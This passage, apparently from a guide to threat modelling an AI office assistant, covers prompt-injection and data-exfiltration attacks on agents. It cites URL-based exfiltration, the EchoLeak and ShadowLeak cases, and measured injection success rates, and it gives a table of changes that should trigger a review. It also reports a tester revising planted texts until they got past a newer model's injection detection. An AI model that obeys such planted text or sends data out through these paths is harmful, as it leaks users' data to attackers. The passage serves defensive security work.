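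Johann Rehberger had described the trick with fixed addresses in 2023, according to *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, a post on his blog, Embrace The Red. The post considers OpenAI's later check against an index of public addresses a significant improvement, but warns that an attacker could still build a code from pages already in the index. Ayush Paul's attack on Anthropic's Claude, which Willison reported, used much the same idea. Modellers can therefore anticipate some attacks by reading about earlier ones.

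A threat model written in July 2025 would have been wrong by September if it had recorded only the first technique and marked it as fixed. Recording the path from incoming mail, through the mailbox, to a web request would have kept it correct on this point. As with the chat window after EchoLeak, the modeller should keep the path in the model and record the fix as a defence, with its date.

Recording whole paths does not keep the likelihood ratings current. Planted texts that had worked on Sonnet 4.5 failed when Guy switched to Sonnet 4.6, which identified them as injections. He started again, and after several rounds of changes he had a text that worked every time. A tester who stopped after the first failures would have concluded that the new model had closed the path.

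The software around the model can matter as much as the model. Chen and colleagues found that third-party attacks on agents running GPT-5.2 succeeded 46.7% of the time in OpenAI's agent software and 35.6% of the time in OpenClaw. Some of this gap may come from the method, because their example of a stand-in agent also used OpenAI's software, and attacks developed there might work less well elsewhere. The result is still a good reason to retest when a vendor changes the software but keeps the same model.

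### Changes that should trigger a review

A list of triggers tells the team which parts of the threat model to reopen, so that it doesn't have to revise the whole document each time. For the office assistant, the list might look like this:

| Change | What to review |
|---|---|
| A new integration, or a new action in an existing one | Every path that could use it as a channel, store or sink |
| A new form, import or synchronised system that feeds a store | Who can write to that store |
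| A new model | Likelihood ratings based on tests, starting with the influence probes |
| New agent software, filters or approval rules | The same ratings, and any path set aside because of an approval prompt |
| A memory feature, or a new limit on what one conversation can combine | Whether the limit works in every order |
| A fix for a reported attack | Other ways to use the same channel and sink |
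| A new app or messaging service where employees can use the assistant | Whether the existing defences work there too |
| A published attack on a similar product | Whether the office assistant has the same path |

The row about apps reflects a problem that Embrace The Red describes. After OpenAI added its first check on image addresses in December 2023, ChatGPT's macOS and iOS apps still lacked it. A threat model that listed the check as a defence for "ChatGPT" would have been wrong for anyone using those apps.

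Triggers work only if someone notices the change. A vendor can replace a model or filter on its own servers without telling customers, and OpenAI did not tell Radware when it fixed ShadowLeak. Outside testers can run a few known probes every week, but these will reveal only changes that affect the probes' results. The vendor's own team can do better by checking the threat model at each release, provided a busy product team does not treat the check as a formality.

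Reviews also take time. If the vendor changed the office assistant's model every month, repeating all 15 first-list tests by hand would take almost a quarter of one tester's working time. The team could save time by repeating only the regression tests and the tests of the highest-ranked paths. But the lower-ranked paths would then keep ratings based on an older model, and the team would not know whether the new model had made any of them easier to attack.
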